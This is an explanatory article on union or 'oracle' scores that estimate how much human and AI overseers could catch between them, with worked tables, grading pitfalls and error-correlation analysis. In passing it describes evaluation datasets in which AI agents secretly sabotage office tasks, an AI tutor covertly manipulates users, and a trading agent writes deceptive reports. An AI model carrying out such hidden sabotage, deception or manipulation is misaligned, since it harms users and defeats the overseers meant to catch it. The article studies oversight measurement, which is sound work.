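# Union scoring of human and AI judgements: estimating what oversight could have caught

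## What a union score measures

Oversight of artificial intelligence means checking what an AI system produces or does, and stepping in when the result is wrong or harmful. People rate a model's answers during training, test the finished model before release, and monitor at least some of what it does in use. Other AI systems now do part of this checking. A union score estimates how much human and AI checkers could catch between them. A human and an AI answer the same questions separately, and the score is the share of questions that at least one of them got right. Some papers call this oracle accuracy.

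A union score is usually well above the accuracy of any real method of combining the human and AI judgements. The difference looks like waste, because either the human or the AI had the correct judgement and the team failed to use it.

### Why anyone expects humans and AI to complement each other

Most of these checks end with a human judgement, and those judgements are getting harder to make well. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes how each generation of models produces longer and more complex output, raters under time pressure make mistakes, and training then builds those mistakes into the model. Raters can end up rewarding output that merely looks good.

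AI oversight is easier to scale than human oversight and often more accurate, but it also misses things. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI overseer may share blind spots with the system it monitors. Deceptive input can also fool it. Researchers hope that humans and AI miss different things, so that the two together miss less than either does alone. They call this complementarity.

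There are decent reasons to expect people and AI models to make different mistakes. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) traces the differences to two sources, the information each has and what each can do with the same information. A radiologist, for example, can talk to the patient and read the medical record, while an image model may have only the pixels of the scan. As for capability, people bring beliefs about the physical and social world and can often handle a task after a few tries. Models need far more examples, but they pick up small variations in data that people overlook.

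Some of this shows up in oversight tasks as well. Xu and colleagues gave people and a model transcripts from Hidden Agenda, a test in which an AI tutor secretly tries to steer its user into something unsafe. The cases that only the humans judged correctly involved social manipulation, such as a tutor trying to get a researcher's email address, while those that only the model judged correctly involved technical threats, such as suspicious links disguised as study material. The split is neat but rests on few cases. Going by the study's accuracies, the human and model verdicts differed on just 13 of the 60 Hidden Agenda transcripts in the test set.

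A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer writing one will often need to argue that somebody would notice if the system misbehaved, and a high union score looks like evidence for that claim.

### The four cells

Every quantity in this subject is calculated from one small table, and Xu and colleagues provide a good example. Their test set had 952 items covering specialist knowledge, factual questions, long-document reading and the detection of deception. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The human answer on each item was the majority vote of paid raters who had no specialist training and did not see the model's answer. Grading both answers against a reference answer (the one graders treat as correct) sorts each item into one of four cells.

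| | Human right | Human wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 390 (41.0%) | 266 (27.9%) | 656 (68.9%) |
| **AI wrong** | 85 (8.9%) | 211 (22.2%) | 296 (31.1%) |
| **Total** | 475 (49.9%) | 477 (50.1%) | 952 |

The margins give the accuracy of each source alone, 49.9% for the humans and 68.9% for the AI. The union score adds up every cell except the bottom right, so 390 + 266 + 85 = 741 items, or 77.8%. The remaining 211 items are shared failures, where both answers are wrong and no choice between them can be right.

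The two off-diagonal cells are *opportunity*, the share of items on which the human is right and the AI is wrong (here 8.9%), and *risk*, the share on which the human is wrong and the AI is right (here 27.9%). The second is called risk because choosing the human's judgement on those items would replace a right judgement with a wrong one. Shi and colleagues use both terms in this sense.

*Headroom* is the union score minus the accuracy of the better single source. There is a shortcut for it. The union score equals the AI's accuracy plus the opportunity (68.9 + 8.9), and it also equals the human accuracy plus the risk (49.9 + 27.9). Both sums come to 77.8. Subtracting the AI's accuracy therefore leaves the opportunity, subtracting the human accuracy leaves the risk, and subtracting the higher of the two accuracies leaves whichever is smaller:

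headroom = union score − max(human accuracy, AI accuracy) = min(opportunity, risk)

In this example the AI is the better source and the headroom is 8.9 points, or 85 items.

That definition measures headroom from the better of the two scores, whereas Xu and colleagues always subtract the AI's accuracy. This makes no difference for the full set, but it does for Hidden Agenda, where the humans were slightly ahead (83.3% against 81.7%). They report headroom of 11.7 points, or seven items, for that dataset. Measured from the humans' accuracy, it is 10 points, or six items.

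Similar union scores can also hide different amounts of headroom. Shi and colleagues ran a larger study on 3,957 safety-related items, pairing human committees with Anthropic's Sonnet model, and got a union score of 78.0%, close to the 77.8% above. But the humans scored 62.5% and the AI 65.3%, so the headroom was 12.7 points, nearly half as much again as in the smaller study. The two accuracies alone don't determine the union score either. With the smaller study's 475 correct human answers and 656 correct AI answers, the union could be as low as 68.9%, if the humans were right only where the AI was too, or as high as 100%, if the humans were right wherever the AI was wrong. Calculating the union score therefore requires the item-by-item table, which shows where the errors overlap.

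### How much of the headroom a real rule used

Xu and colleagues then tried to achieve this gain in practice by testing several deferral rules, also called routers, which decide item by item whether to use the human's answer or the AI's. One of the two best rules reached 69.3%. It used the human's answer only if the human's confidence was above one threshold and the AI's was below another.

The *capture rate* is the gain over the better single source, divided by the headroom. The study reports 4.7%, calculated from item counts (4 out of 85). The rounded percentages give about 4.5% (0.4 / 8.9). Even this small figure slightly overstates the rule's success, because a net gain of four items in 952 is far too small to distinguish from no gain. Xu and colleagues put their chance of detecting an effect of that size at around 5%. The rule captured so little mainly because the AI was often confident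 on the items it got wrong.

Capture rates can also be negative. Shi and colleagues evaluated 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, calibration method and human–model pairing. They picked the best-performing routing policy for each combination after seeing the test results, which should favour the policies, but on average they still scored 0.3 points below the better single source.

### The chooser nobody employed

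The union score of 77.8% assumes a chooser who always picks the correct source when exactly one is right, which happens on 351 of the 952 items. On the other 601, the choice makes no difference because both sources are right or both are wrong. A chooser who tossed a coin would expect to get about half of the 351 right and score 59.4% overall, well below the AI alone. Always trusting the AI gets 266 of the 351 right, or 76%, so a chooser has to beat that to add anything. The best rule got 270.

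The union score is counterfactual: it is the accuracy that would have resulted if someone with the answer key had picked between the two answers on every item. Nobody in the study could choose that way, and no amount of diligence would have guaranteed the same result. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that measures of this kind depend on the true answers and summarise past cases, so they cannot guide a person who has to decide now whether to trust the AI. A person who already knew the true answer would not need the AI's prediction.

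The union score is a valid upper limit on the score of any procedure that picks one of the two recorded answers. If it is barely higher than the better source's own score, a deferral rule for those two sources isn't worth building, and a quick calculation can show this before anyone spends months on one. The limit does not predict how well such a procedure will do, though people sometimes read it that way.

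### Where the idea comes from

The union score predates modern language models. It comes from pattern recognition, where researchers build committees of classifiers, programs that each sort an object into a category. *A theoretical study on six classifier fusion strategies* (Kuncheva, 2002) gave error formulas for six ways of combining classifiers, including averaging, majority voting and the "oracle". Wozniak (2010) defines the oracle as a committee that counts as correct if at least one of its classifiers recognises the object correctly. Experimenters used this abstract committee as an upper limit on how well real committees could perform.

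Souza, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2018), in *Online local pool generation for dynamic classifier selection*, describe a method that keeps adding classifiers to a pool until at least one of them labels each training example correctly, so the oracle's accuracy on those examples is 100% by construction. Selection methods still struggled to find the right classifier, even when it was certain to be in the pool. Souza and colleagues attribute this partly to the oracle using the whole dataset, while the selector has only the few known examples near the new case.

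The same measure was later used in language-model routing, where a router sends each query to one of several models to save money or gain accuracy. Benchmarks such as RouterBench compare routers with an oracle that credits the pool whenever any model answered correctly. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, found that with eight models this oracle beat the best single model by 9.7 to 30.7 points, depending on the benchmark. They take this as proof that complementary answers exist, and measure separately whether the query reveals which model has the right one. Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, notes that a router selects a model before the answer arrives, while the hindsight oracle gives credit after all the models have answered.

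Research on human-AI teams has a measure similar to headroom that also includes shared failures. Hemmer and colleagues define *complementarity potential* as the gap between the better team member's score and a perfect score. In their illustration of 25 decisions, the AI gets 13 wrong, the human gets 15 wrong, and both fail on 5, so the potential is 13. The human got eight of those 13 right, and this "inherent" part of the potential is the same as headroom. The other five are shared failures, which Hemmer and colleagues count as "collaborative" potential because two people, or a person and a machine, can sometimes reach an answer by talking that neither had at the start. In their example, a doctor diagnoses a malignant tumour and the AI finds no cancer, but after pooling the scan and the patient's history they correctly settle on a benign tumour.

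Questions that both the humans and the AI get wrong set a hard floor on errors for a deferral rule, which can only pick between existing answers, but not necessarily for people working together with an AI. Xu and colleagues say that no human-AI combination can get past their 211 shared failures, which is too strong, and their own study contains a small counterexample. On 11 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of extremely difficult academic problems, the unassisted raters and the AI both scored zero, so the union score was also zero. A procedure that split each question into subtasks and shared them between the AI and the raters got two right, though two questions is not much evidence.

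So the union score can underestimate what a team could achieve by collaborating, and overestimate what it could achieve by only choosing between the human and AI answers. SHADE-Arena, the dataset with the most headroom in the study, illustrates the difficulty. It consists of transcripts in which an AI agent carries out an office task and, in some cases, also completes a hidden harmful one. Human and AI raters had to say whether the agent's behaviour was suspicious. On 64 test transcripts, the AI rater was right 57.8% of the time and the humans 42.2%, while the union score was 79.7%. That left 21.9 points of headroom over the AI rater, or 14 transcripts, but the best deferral rule did no better than the AI rater alone.

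Some of these 14 items may be missed chances to catch sabotage, since Xu and colleagues found that people picked up on fraud patterns familiar from everyday life. But the same raters did worse than chance overall, and a person guessing on yes/no questions will correctly answer many items that the AI gets wrong. A correct answer may also have been a "no" on a harmless transcript, where there was no sabotage to catch. The table shows the same 14 items in the same cell whichever explanation is true. When is the difference between the union score and the team's score a fair estimate of the oversight that was lost?

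## Collecting human and AI answers that can be compared

The difference is a fair estimate only if each item is in the right cell. An item may be in the "only the human was right" cell because a person noticed something the AI missed, but also because the reference answer was wrong or the grading program misread the AI's reply. Researchers can prevent many of these errors when they choose the items, the people and the model, and when they decide how to count and grade the answers. The two studies of oversight tasks differ at almost every step.

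| | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Items** | 1,886 from 9 sources | 3,957 from 8 datasets |
| **Subjects** | Specialist knowledge, facts, long documents, deception | Facts, reasoning, values, bias, unsafe agent actions, deception |
| **People** | 420 online raters | 416 online raters |
| **AI** | GPT-5-mini | Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash |
| **AI answers per item** | 20 | 5 |
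| **Human answers per item** | 3 to 5, capped at 3 | 3 in each of three conditions |

Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements, exactly nine per item. For each item, three raters worked alone, three saw a model's suggested answers, and three worked through subtasks that a model had mostly filled in. Only the 11,871 judgements from raters who worked alone belong in a union score.

The human and the AI must answer the same items because the cells count pairs of answers. They must also answer separately because people copy answers they see. When a rater adopts a wrong AI answer on an item they would have got right alone, the item counts as a shared failure instead of "only the human was right", and the table understates what an independent person would have caught. Shi and colleagues therefore kept only tasks for which they could get independent answers from the model, a rater and a reference.

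In practice, human answers aren't always kept separate from AI. Xu and colleagues told their raters that they could use the internet and other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely exclusively on AI. Shi and colleagues banned outside help for one dataset, but the other instructions they checked didn't rule out web search, and they don't know what the raters did. If a rater asks a chatbot, the answer is AI-assisted but labelled as unassisted. If the chatbot makes the same mistakes as the AI under test, the estimated opportunity for oversight shrinks. A better chatbot could increase it, but people would then get credit for another model's work.

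### Choosing the items

Opportunity cannot exceed the AI's error rate, so a dataset on which the AI makes almost no errors is of little use for studying complementarity. Xu and colleagues left out SimpleQA Verified, a set of 300 short factual questions, because GPT-5-mini got 98.3% of the test items right. Of the remaining 1,586 items, they used 40% to fit their deferral rules and the other 952, shown in the four-cell table, for testing.

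Shi and colleagues screened more strictly. They reviewed more than forty candidate datasets, ran a screening model on 100 to 200 items from each one that looked suitable, and kept only the datasets on which the model scored below 70%. This removed several tasks close to real oversight work. For instance, the screening model scored 95.8% at detecting backdoors in code and 96% on a dataset about reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in the measure it is trained on.

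That is a sensible way to find tasks on which people might help, but it means the 12.7% opportunity describes hard datasets, not ordinary traffic. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of the items, and the unassisted raters were right on about 37% of those. If the AI were right 96% of the time in ordinary use and people still corrected 37% of its errors, the opportunity would be 0.37 × 4%, or about 1.5%. Even this is a guess, because the AI's errors on easy cases may be easier or harder for people to spot than its errors on hard ones.

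Xu and colleagues instead looked for datasets on which AI substantially outperforms lay people, which favours risk over opportunity. This difference in selection probably explains part of the gap between their opportunity of 8.9% and the later study's 12.7%. Selection also matters within a single study. In theirs, the headroom was 15.6 points on the 122 test items where GPT-5-mini was least confident, against 8.9 on the full test set.

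A pooled figure also depends on how many items each dataset contributes. In the larger study, 1,227 of the 3,957 items come from CulturalBench, which tests knowledge of different cultures, and 106 come from SHADE-Arena, which tests the ability to spot sabotage. Cultural knowledge therefore counts more than eleven times as much as spotting sabotage. If researchers publish the four cells for each dataset, readers can weight the datasets to suit their own use.

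Dropping a dataset after collection has started can also change the result, whether or not anyone intends it. Shi and colleagues withdrew two datasets, one because it was unrealistic and slow to rate, and the other because it overlapped with a dataset they kept. They disclosed this because undisclosed removals make complementarity results impossible to reproduce.

### Choosing the people and the model

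Both teams recruited through Prolific, a website for hiring study participants, from a pool of people who do AI-related tasks. The raters in the smaller study answered about 18 items each in 53 minutes, and a red border appeared around the answer box if they spent more than ten minutes on one. Xu and colleagues point out that using experts could change the results, particularly on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A safety case that relies on trained security staff can't use a union score measured on crowd workers, because that score might be too low for the staff, or too high if they have half a minute per case.

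The number of people behind a result can be much smaller than the headline figure. In the larger study, 11 raters gave all the unassisted answers, about 175 each, to the 640 items from SafeAgentBench, which covers whether a household robot should carry out a task. In a group this small, one careless or unusually sharp person can shift the result, and adding items doesn't solve that problem.

Readers can only allow for this if researchers report it, and many don't. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images and text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to describe how they recruited the human sample and any important differences between the human test and the AI test. Reports of union scores need to include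 the same information.

The choice of model matters at least as much. On 240 test questions from FACTS Search, which people can answer by looking things up, unassisted raters scored 80.4%. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, scored 7.9%, and on 73.8% of the questions the raters were right and Qwen was wrong. Gemini, which could search the web, scored 89.2%, so the opportunity could not have been more than 10.8%. Anyone can get a large opportunity by pairing people with a weak model. Headroom gives some protection against this because it is measured from the better source's score, and for Qwen it was only 1.3 points. Because the results depend on the model, a union score goes out of date when a developer replaces that model.

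Public benchmarks can bias the result the other way. Xu and colleagues warn that GPT-5-mini may have seen some of the questions in training. That would raise its score and make the opportunity look smaller than it would be on new cases.

### How many answers to each item

A model can answer the same question differently each time. Shi and colleagues sampled Qwen3.5-9B five times on questions from the earlier study, and it changed its verdict on 37.9% of them. Researchers therefore take several samples and use the most common answer. For multiple-choice questions, Xu and colleagues used the most frequent of 20 answers. For free-text questions, they grouped answers that meant the same thing and used the largest group.

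Voting works the same way for people and can change the human score a lot. Suppose each rater has a 60% chance of being right on a yes/no question, independently of the others. A majority vote of three is right if all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), for a total of 64.8%. A majority vote of seven is right 71.0% of the time. But if each rater has only a 40% chance, voting lowers accuracy, to 35.2% with three raters.

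Majority voting raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others. In the smaller study, a single rater was right 43.5% of the time and the majority vote 49.9%. On SHADE-Arena, where single raters did worse than a coin toss, the vote lowered the score from 43.8% to 42.2%. In the larger study, it raised the CulturalBench score from 60.2% to 71.0%.

The right figure depends on the oversight the score is meant to describe. If one person will review each case, the table should use each rater's answers separately and average the results over raters, because a vote of three takes three times the labour. Researchers should not count the human side as right whenever any of the three raters was right, because that would score the union of three people and an AI, and nobody would know which of the three to believe when they disagreed.

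Comparing panels of unequal size can even reverse a result. Shi and colleagues had some ratings that predated their rating platform and had no label for the type of assistance, so these were counted as unassisted by default. As a result, FACTS Search had 7.26 unassisted answers per question but only about 3.15 assisted ones. The larger panels voted more accurately, which made unassisted raters look better than they were and reversed the apparent effect of assistance. The team removed the old ratings. The same mistake in a union score would raise the human accuracy and probably the union score too. Xu and colleagues avoided the problem by using at most three ratings per item, even where they had five.

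Researchers should also set a rule for breaking ties before they see the results. Xu and colleagues discovered afterwards that they had broken ties one way when choosing the AI's answer and another way when calculating its confidence. The inconsistency affected 14 items, and correcting it would have meant collecting new human data.

### Reading and grading the answers

CulturalBench asks for four true/false judgements per question. Shi and colleagues used a parser to extract these judgements from what raters typed, but their first parser accepted only the form "1: TRUE". Without any warning, it dropped answers typed as "1. TRUE" or as a plain list of the four words. It dropped 25.8% of the unassisted answers but only 0.08% of those in the subtask condition, where the interface restricted what people could type. This difference accounted for most of the subtask method's apparent advantage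 on that dataset. A parser that accepted more formats recovered 1,376 of the 11,043 ratings. Researchers should therefore report the share of unreadable answers separately for each source and condition.

Raters can also answer correctly because of the order of the options. In the smaller study's GPQA Diamond questions, the correct answer was always Option 1. Raters chose Option 1 38.2% of the time on these questions, compared with 20.9% on the other multiple-choice datasets. The overall effect was limited because GPQA made up only 88 of the 952 test items, but a rater who habitually chose the first option would have appeared to correct the AI on graduate-level science.

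Free-text answers are harder to grade, and many teams have another language model grade them. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, measured how much this distorts the apparent benefit of routing. They ran 51,689 queries through four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 model, and a judge model marked each answer as wrong, partly right or fully right. Two of the benchmarks were multiple choice, so they could also check the chosen letter against the answer key.

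| Gain from smallest to largest model | By the judge | By the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| **MMLU** (questions on many subjects) | 15.9 points | 28.9 points |
| **MedQA** (medical questions) | 50.7 points | 40.4 points |

The judge understated the gain on MMLU by 13 points and overstated it on MedQA by 10.3. On MMLU, a length limit cut off 65% of the responses, and the judge often gave unfinished answers low marks even when the letter was right. On MedQA, the larger models wrote confident, well-organised medical prose, and the judge gave it full marks even when the letter was wrong. The answer-key figures are also imperfect because they leave out responses with no readable letter, which were 12.4% of the smallest model's MMLU responses and 5.4% of the largest model's.

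Garg and Sagtani conclude that published estimates of routing headroom are substantially inflated. Their own MMLU result is in the opposite direction, and the table shows gaps between two models, not headroom. They also estimate from the answer key that about 17.9% of MMLU questions are unsolvable for these models. But that is the largest model's error rate (100 − 82.1), and the share that all four models get wrong can't be higher. Their evidence does show that grading errors of 10 points or more are possible in either direction, which is larger than the entire headroom in the smaller human-AI study.

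In a human-AI comparison, a judge with these biases would probably penalise the human answers. Raters tend to type a few words while models write tidy paragraphs, so a judge that rewards polish would move items from "only the human was right" to "only the AI was right".

Strict matching against a stored answer has a different fault. It rejects correct answers written in an unexpected form. In an example from *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a model calculated the tension in a rope as P/(3√6). The automatic grader gave it zero, although the reference answer, √6P/18, is the same quantity. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) found that on one set of questions about images, a judge model accepted 28% to 48% of the answers that the official grader had marked wrong. Each correct answer rejected this way enters the table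 as an AI error. If the human happened to use the expected wording, it also enters as an opportunity for oversight.

### When the reference answer is wrong

Careful grading doesn't help if the answer key is wrong. An error rate of around 3% is common. *Jais 3* (2026) cites an audit of fourteen established benchmarks that removed up to 3.1% of each benchmark's items, often because the reference answer was incorrect or missing. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used patterns in models' responses to flag suspect items. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, as were 3% of the unflagged items.

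Suppose 30 of 1,000 yes/no items (3%) have the wrong reference answer. The humans are truly right on 80% of items, the AI is truly right on 95%, and their errors are independent. When the reference answer is wrong, a wrong response is marked correct, so the item is counted as "only the human was right" if the AI was truly right and the human truly wrong. The expected number of these false items is 30 × 0.95 × 0.2 = 5.7, and the expected number of genuine ones is 970 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 38.8. So 13% of the AI errors that oversight could apparently have caught (5.7 out of 44.5) are actually human mistakes.

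The proportion depends heavily on how good the AI is:

| AI's true accuracy | Genuine "only human right" items | False ones | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 232.8 | 4.2 | 2% |
| 90% | 77.6 | 5.4 | 7% |
| 95% | 38.8 | 5.7 | 13% |
| 99% | 7.8 | 5.9 | 43% |

As the AI improves, the genuine items disappear, while the number of false ones hardly changes. With the 99% AI, the measured headroom is too high, at 1.4 points instead of 0.8. But the measured union score is too low, at 97.4% instead of 99.8%, because on about 24 of the 30 bad items both sources gave the correct answer and were marked wrong.

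Questions with more options produce fewer false items, because the human has to choose the same wrong answer that the key lists. With four options and human errors spread evenly over the three wrong ones, there would be about two false items instead of six. The number would be higher if the key's wrong answer were a popular misconception.

The bottom row of the table is plausible for current models. Ansari and colleagues asked physicists to examine questions from three public-source benchmarks on which the original graders had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model. The physicists traced 148 of the 152 cases to faulty questions, reference answers or grading, and the other four to the model. A person who overruled the AI on those questions would mostly have been agreeing with a mistake.

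Choosing items because models fail them makes this problem worse, since a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong whenever the answer key is wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found that 11.1% of all images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had wrong labels, compared with 61% of the images that all 66 image classifiers got wrong. Shi and colleagues used a milder filter, because they screened whole datasets and not individual items, but they required only that at least 90% of a dataset's labels be accurate. This would allow almost 400 wrong references across the study, and the opportunity cell contains only about 500 items. The true number of errors may be far lower, but the criterion alone doesn't rule out a serious distortion.

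Labels for deception can also record something other than what the raters had to judge. In SHADE-Arena, the raters said whether the agent's behaviour was suspicious, but the reference answer records whether the agent completed its hidden harmful task, so an agent that tried and failed counts as innocent. Shi and colleagues found what looks like a case of this. A model had called a transcript suspicious and the transcript was labelled innocent, but it contained the data theft that the model had described. A rater who skimmed it and answered "no" would have been marked right and the AI wrong, although the rater had missed an attempted sabotage. Some of the 14 SHADE-Arena items that make up the smaller study's headroom over the AI could be of this kind.

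Preference labels can go wrong in a similar way. In Attune, another dataset in the larger study, the task is to choose the better of two chatbot replies. The reference answer is the choice of the person who had the original conversation. In one case, the preferred reply ended with a question about a movie the user had watched. Both models rejected it because nobody had mentioned a movie, while all three unassisted raters chose it, each with middling confidence. The table records this as a human correcting the AI, but neither the raters nor the models could see the earlier conversation, so it is hard to say that the models reasoned badly.

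Disagreement with the answer key is a good guide to which items need checking, but it doesn't establish which answer is right. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the models chose the same answer and that answer differed from the key. A model with access to authoritative sources checked about 1,000 of these questions and found the key wrong in 23.8% and right in 65.4%.

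The "only the human was right" cell is often small enough for experts to check in full. In the smaller study it has 85 items. The checkers shouldn't know which answer came from the human. They should also check a sample from the other three cells, because corrections within this cell can only reduce the opportunity, and in the worked example most of the items with bad answer keys are among the shared failures.

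## Calculating the union and the overlap of errors

Once every item is in the right cell, the rest is arithmetic. The larger of the two oversight studies, by Shi and colleagues, makes a good example because its people and its AI were almost equally accurate. Its four cells, for the majority votes of unassisted raters and for Sonnet, are:

| | Human right | Human wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 49.8% | 15.5% | 65.3% |
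| **AI wrong** | 12.7% | 22.0% | 34.7% |
| **Total** | 62.5% | 37.5% | 100% |

The union score is the AI's accuracy plus the opportunity, which comes to 78.0% (65.3 + 12.7). The headroom is the smaller of the opportunity and the risk, which is 12.7 points.

Pairing the same raters with Gemini gives similar figures: an opportunity of 13.2%, a risk of 14.2% and a union score of 76.6%.

### Excess joint error

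The usual benchmark for judging the 12.7 points is independence between human and AI errors. If the errors were independent, the humans would be right on 62.5% of Sonnet's errors, the same as their accuracy on all items. The opportunity would be 0.625 × 0.347 = 21.7%, and the union score would be 87.0%. The humans were actually right on only 36.7% of Sonnet's errors.

*Excess joint error* measures this overlap. It is the share of items that both sources get wrong, minus the share that independence predicts:

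excess joint error = P(both wrong) − P(human wrong) × P(AI wrong) = 22.0 − (37.5% × 34.7%) = 22.0 − 13.0 = 9.0 points

The opportunity falls short of its independent value by the same 9.0 points (21.7 − 9.0 = 12.7), because the two accuracies fix the row and column totals of the table. Each extra point in the "both wrong" cell lowers "only the human was right" and "only the AI was right" by one point each. So the risk also falls by 9.0 points, from 24.5% to 15.5%.

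Overlap therefore removed about two-fifths of the headroom that independent errors would have given. It removed about the same proportion in the smaller study by Xu and colleagues, where the headroom was 8.9% rather than the 15.5% predicted by independence. That study had less headroom mainly because its raters were less accurate, not because their errors overlapped unusually with the AI's.

The human and the AI will tend to fail on the same items if some items are harder for both. Suppose half the items are easy and half are hard, and the human and the AI are each right on 90% of the easy items and 40% of the hard ones. Even if their errors are independent within each half, both fail on 1% of the easy items and 36% of the hard ones, or 18.5% overall. Multiplying their overall error rates (35% each) predicts only 12.3%.

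Some of the overlap with Sonnet arises because some datasets were harder than others for both sources. The following table uses the published accuracies and union scores for the 3,163 test items.

| Dataset | Items | Human | Sonnet | Union score | Headroom | Excess joint error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CulturalBench** (cultural knowledge) | 1,227 | 71.0% | 72.8% | 83.7% | 10.9 | 8.4 |
| **SafeAgentBench** (household robot tasks) | 511 | 84.7% | 78.3% | 88.3% | 3.6 | 8.4 |
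| **Attune** (choosing the better reply) | 412 | 46.1% | 53.4% | 70.4% | 17.0 | 4.5 |
| **Liar's Bench** (deceptive messages) | 371 | 46.9% | 46.6% | 61.5% | 14.6 | 10.1 |
| **FACTS Search** (looking up facts) | 240 | 80.4% | 81.2% | 91.2% | 10.0 | 5.1 |
| **BBEH-Safety** (reasoning puzzles) | 238 | 39.9% | 49.2% | 60.5% | 11.3 | 9.0 |
| **SHADE-Arena** (hidden sabotage) | 106 | about 61% | 68.9% | 84.9% | 16.0 | about 3 |
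| **Diff-Aware** (bias and fairness) | 58 | 37.9% | 84.5% | 91.4% | 6.9 | −1.0 |

The excess joint error is 9.2 points when all test items are pooled. The average of the last column, weighted by number of items, is 7.5 points. Differences between datasets therefore explain 1.7 points of the excess, and the rest comes from people and Sonnet failing on the same questions within a dataset.

The table also shows that just over half of the opportunity, meaning the test items that only the humans got right, comes from CulturalBench and Attune, and neither is about catching dangerous behaviour. Attune has the most headroom, but the humans and the AI both score close to 50% on its choice between two replies, so many of their correct answers could be luck.

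Some of the errors differ because either the humans or Sonnet more readily judged cases to be deceptive or unsafe. One part of Liar's Bench consists of reports by an AI trading agent that has received insider tips. Sonnet wrongly called 31 honest reports deceptive that the humans judged correctly, while the humans wrongly called only two deceptive that Sonnet judged correctly. But Sonnet also caught four deceptive reports that the humans missed. On SafeAgentBench tasks with explicitly specified objects and actions, the humans correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet correctly refused two that the humans accepted. Sonnet also correctly accepted 15 safe tasks that the humans refused, while the humans correctly accepted one that Sonnet refused. All of these disagreements count towards the opportunity or the risk, but a developer might capture some of the gain without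 involving humans, by adjusting Sonnet to call fewer trading reports deceptive and refuse more household tasks.

### What the two accuracies leave open

As the smaller study's figures showed, the two accuracies alone put only loose limits on the union score. To derive those limits, call the human accuracy *h* and the AI accuracy *a*. The opportunity can't be larger than *h*, because the human has to be right, or larger than 1 − *a*, because the AI has to be wrong. It also can't be smaller than *h* − *a*: even if the human is right everywhere the AI is right, any remaining correct answers must fall on the AI's errors. Adding *a* to these limits gives

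max(*h*, *a*) ≤ union score ≤ min(1, *h* + *a*)

With accuracies of 62.5% and 65.3%, the union score could be anywhere from 65.3% to 100%. In work on routing oracles, Teng-Ruei Chen proves that every value in this range is possible. The same holds for any number of sources, where the lower limit is the best single accuracy and the upper limit is the sum of the accuracies, capped at 100%.

The limits are sometimes tight. On SimpleQA Verified, GPT-5-mini scored 98.3%, so the union score has to be between 98.3% and 100%. On Humanity's Last Exam, raters scored 12.5% and the AI 19.3%, so the union score can't be above 31.8%. But the limits are wide when both sources have middling accuracy. Multiplying the error rates to get a single estimate would have given a union score of 87.0% here, which is nine points too high. People often multiply error rates this way when they argue that several safety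 checks will rarely all fail.

### People and models as partners

If the aim is to catch a model's errors, a second model is much cheaper than a panel of people. Shi and colleagues compared the two options using the correlation between errors, which is the excess joint error put on a standard scale:

correlation = excess joint error / √(*h*(1 − *h*) × *a*(1 − *a*))

It is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when the two sources fail on exactly the same items. On the test items, the results were:

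| Pair | Error correlation | Union score | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Humans and Sonnet** | 0.41 | 79.1% | 12.1 |
| **Humans and Gemini** | 0.41 | 78.1% | 13.2 |
| **Sonnet and Gemini** | 0.60 | 74.9% | 7.9 |

The humans were less accurate (64.6%) than Gemini (64.9%) or Sonnet (67.0%), but they were a more useful partner for each model than the other model was. Choosing an overseer by accuracy alone would therefore have led to the wrong choice. The humans were right on 37% of Sonnet's errors, compared with 24% for Gemini, and they corrected more of those errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

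This comparison has two problems. First, each human answer pools the judgements of three people, while each model answer pools five samples from one model, which will tend to share that model's blind spots. A panel of three different models might do better than Gemini alone. Second, random errors lower the correlation. Someone who tosses a coin for every answer makes errors that are uncorrelated with everyone else's, so part of the humans' advantage could come from carelessness and lucky guesses.

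Other studies also find that models tend to fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on a set of four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, even if they came from different developers. This suggests that a second model will become a worse check on the first as both improve. This measure differs from the error correlation above. A union score doesn't depend on whether two wrong answers match, but a deferral rule might, because when both sources give the same wrong answer, no disagreement prompts a closer look.

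Research on forecasting reports much higher correlations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three language models on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared the errors of people and GPT-5 models and found correlations of 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.22 on the results of 43 social science experiments. They tried to make the models' errors less like people's, for instance by asking for contrarian reasoning, but the correlation became negative in only one of 12 cases.

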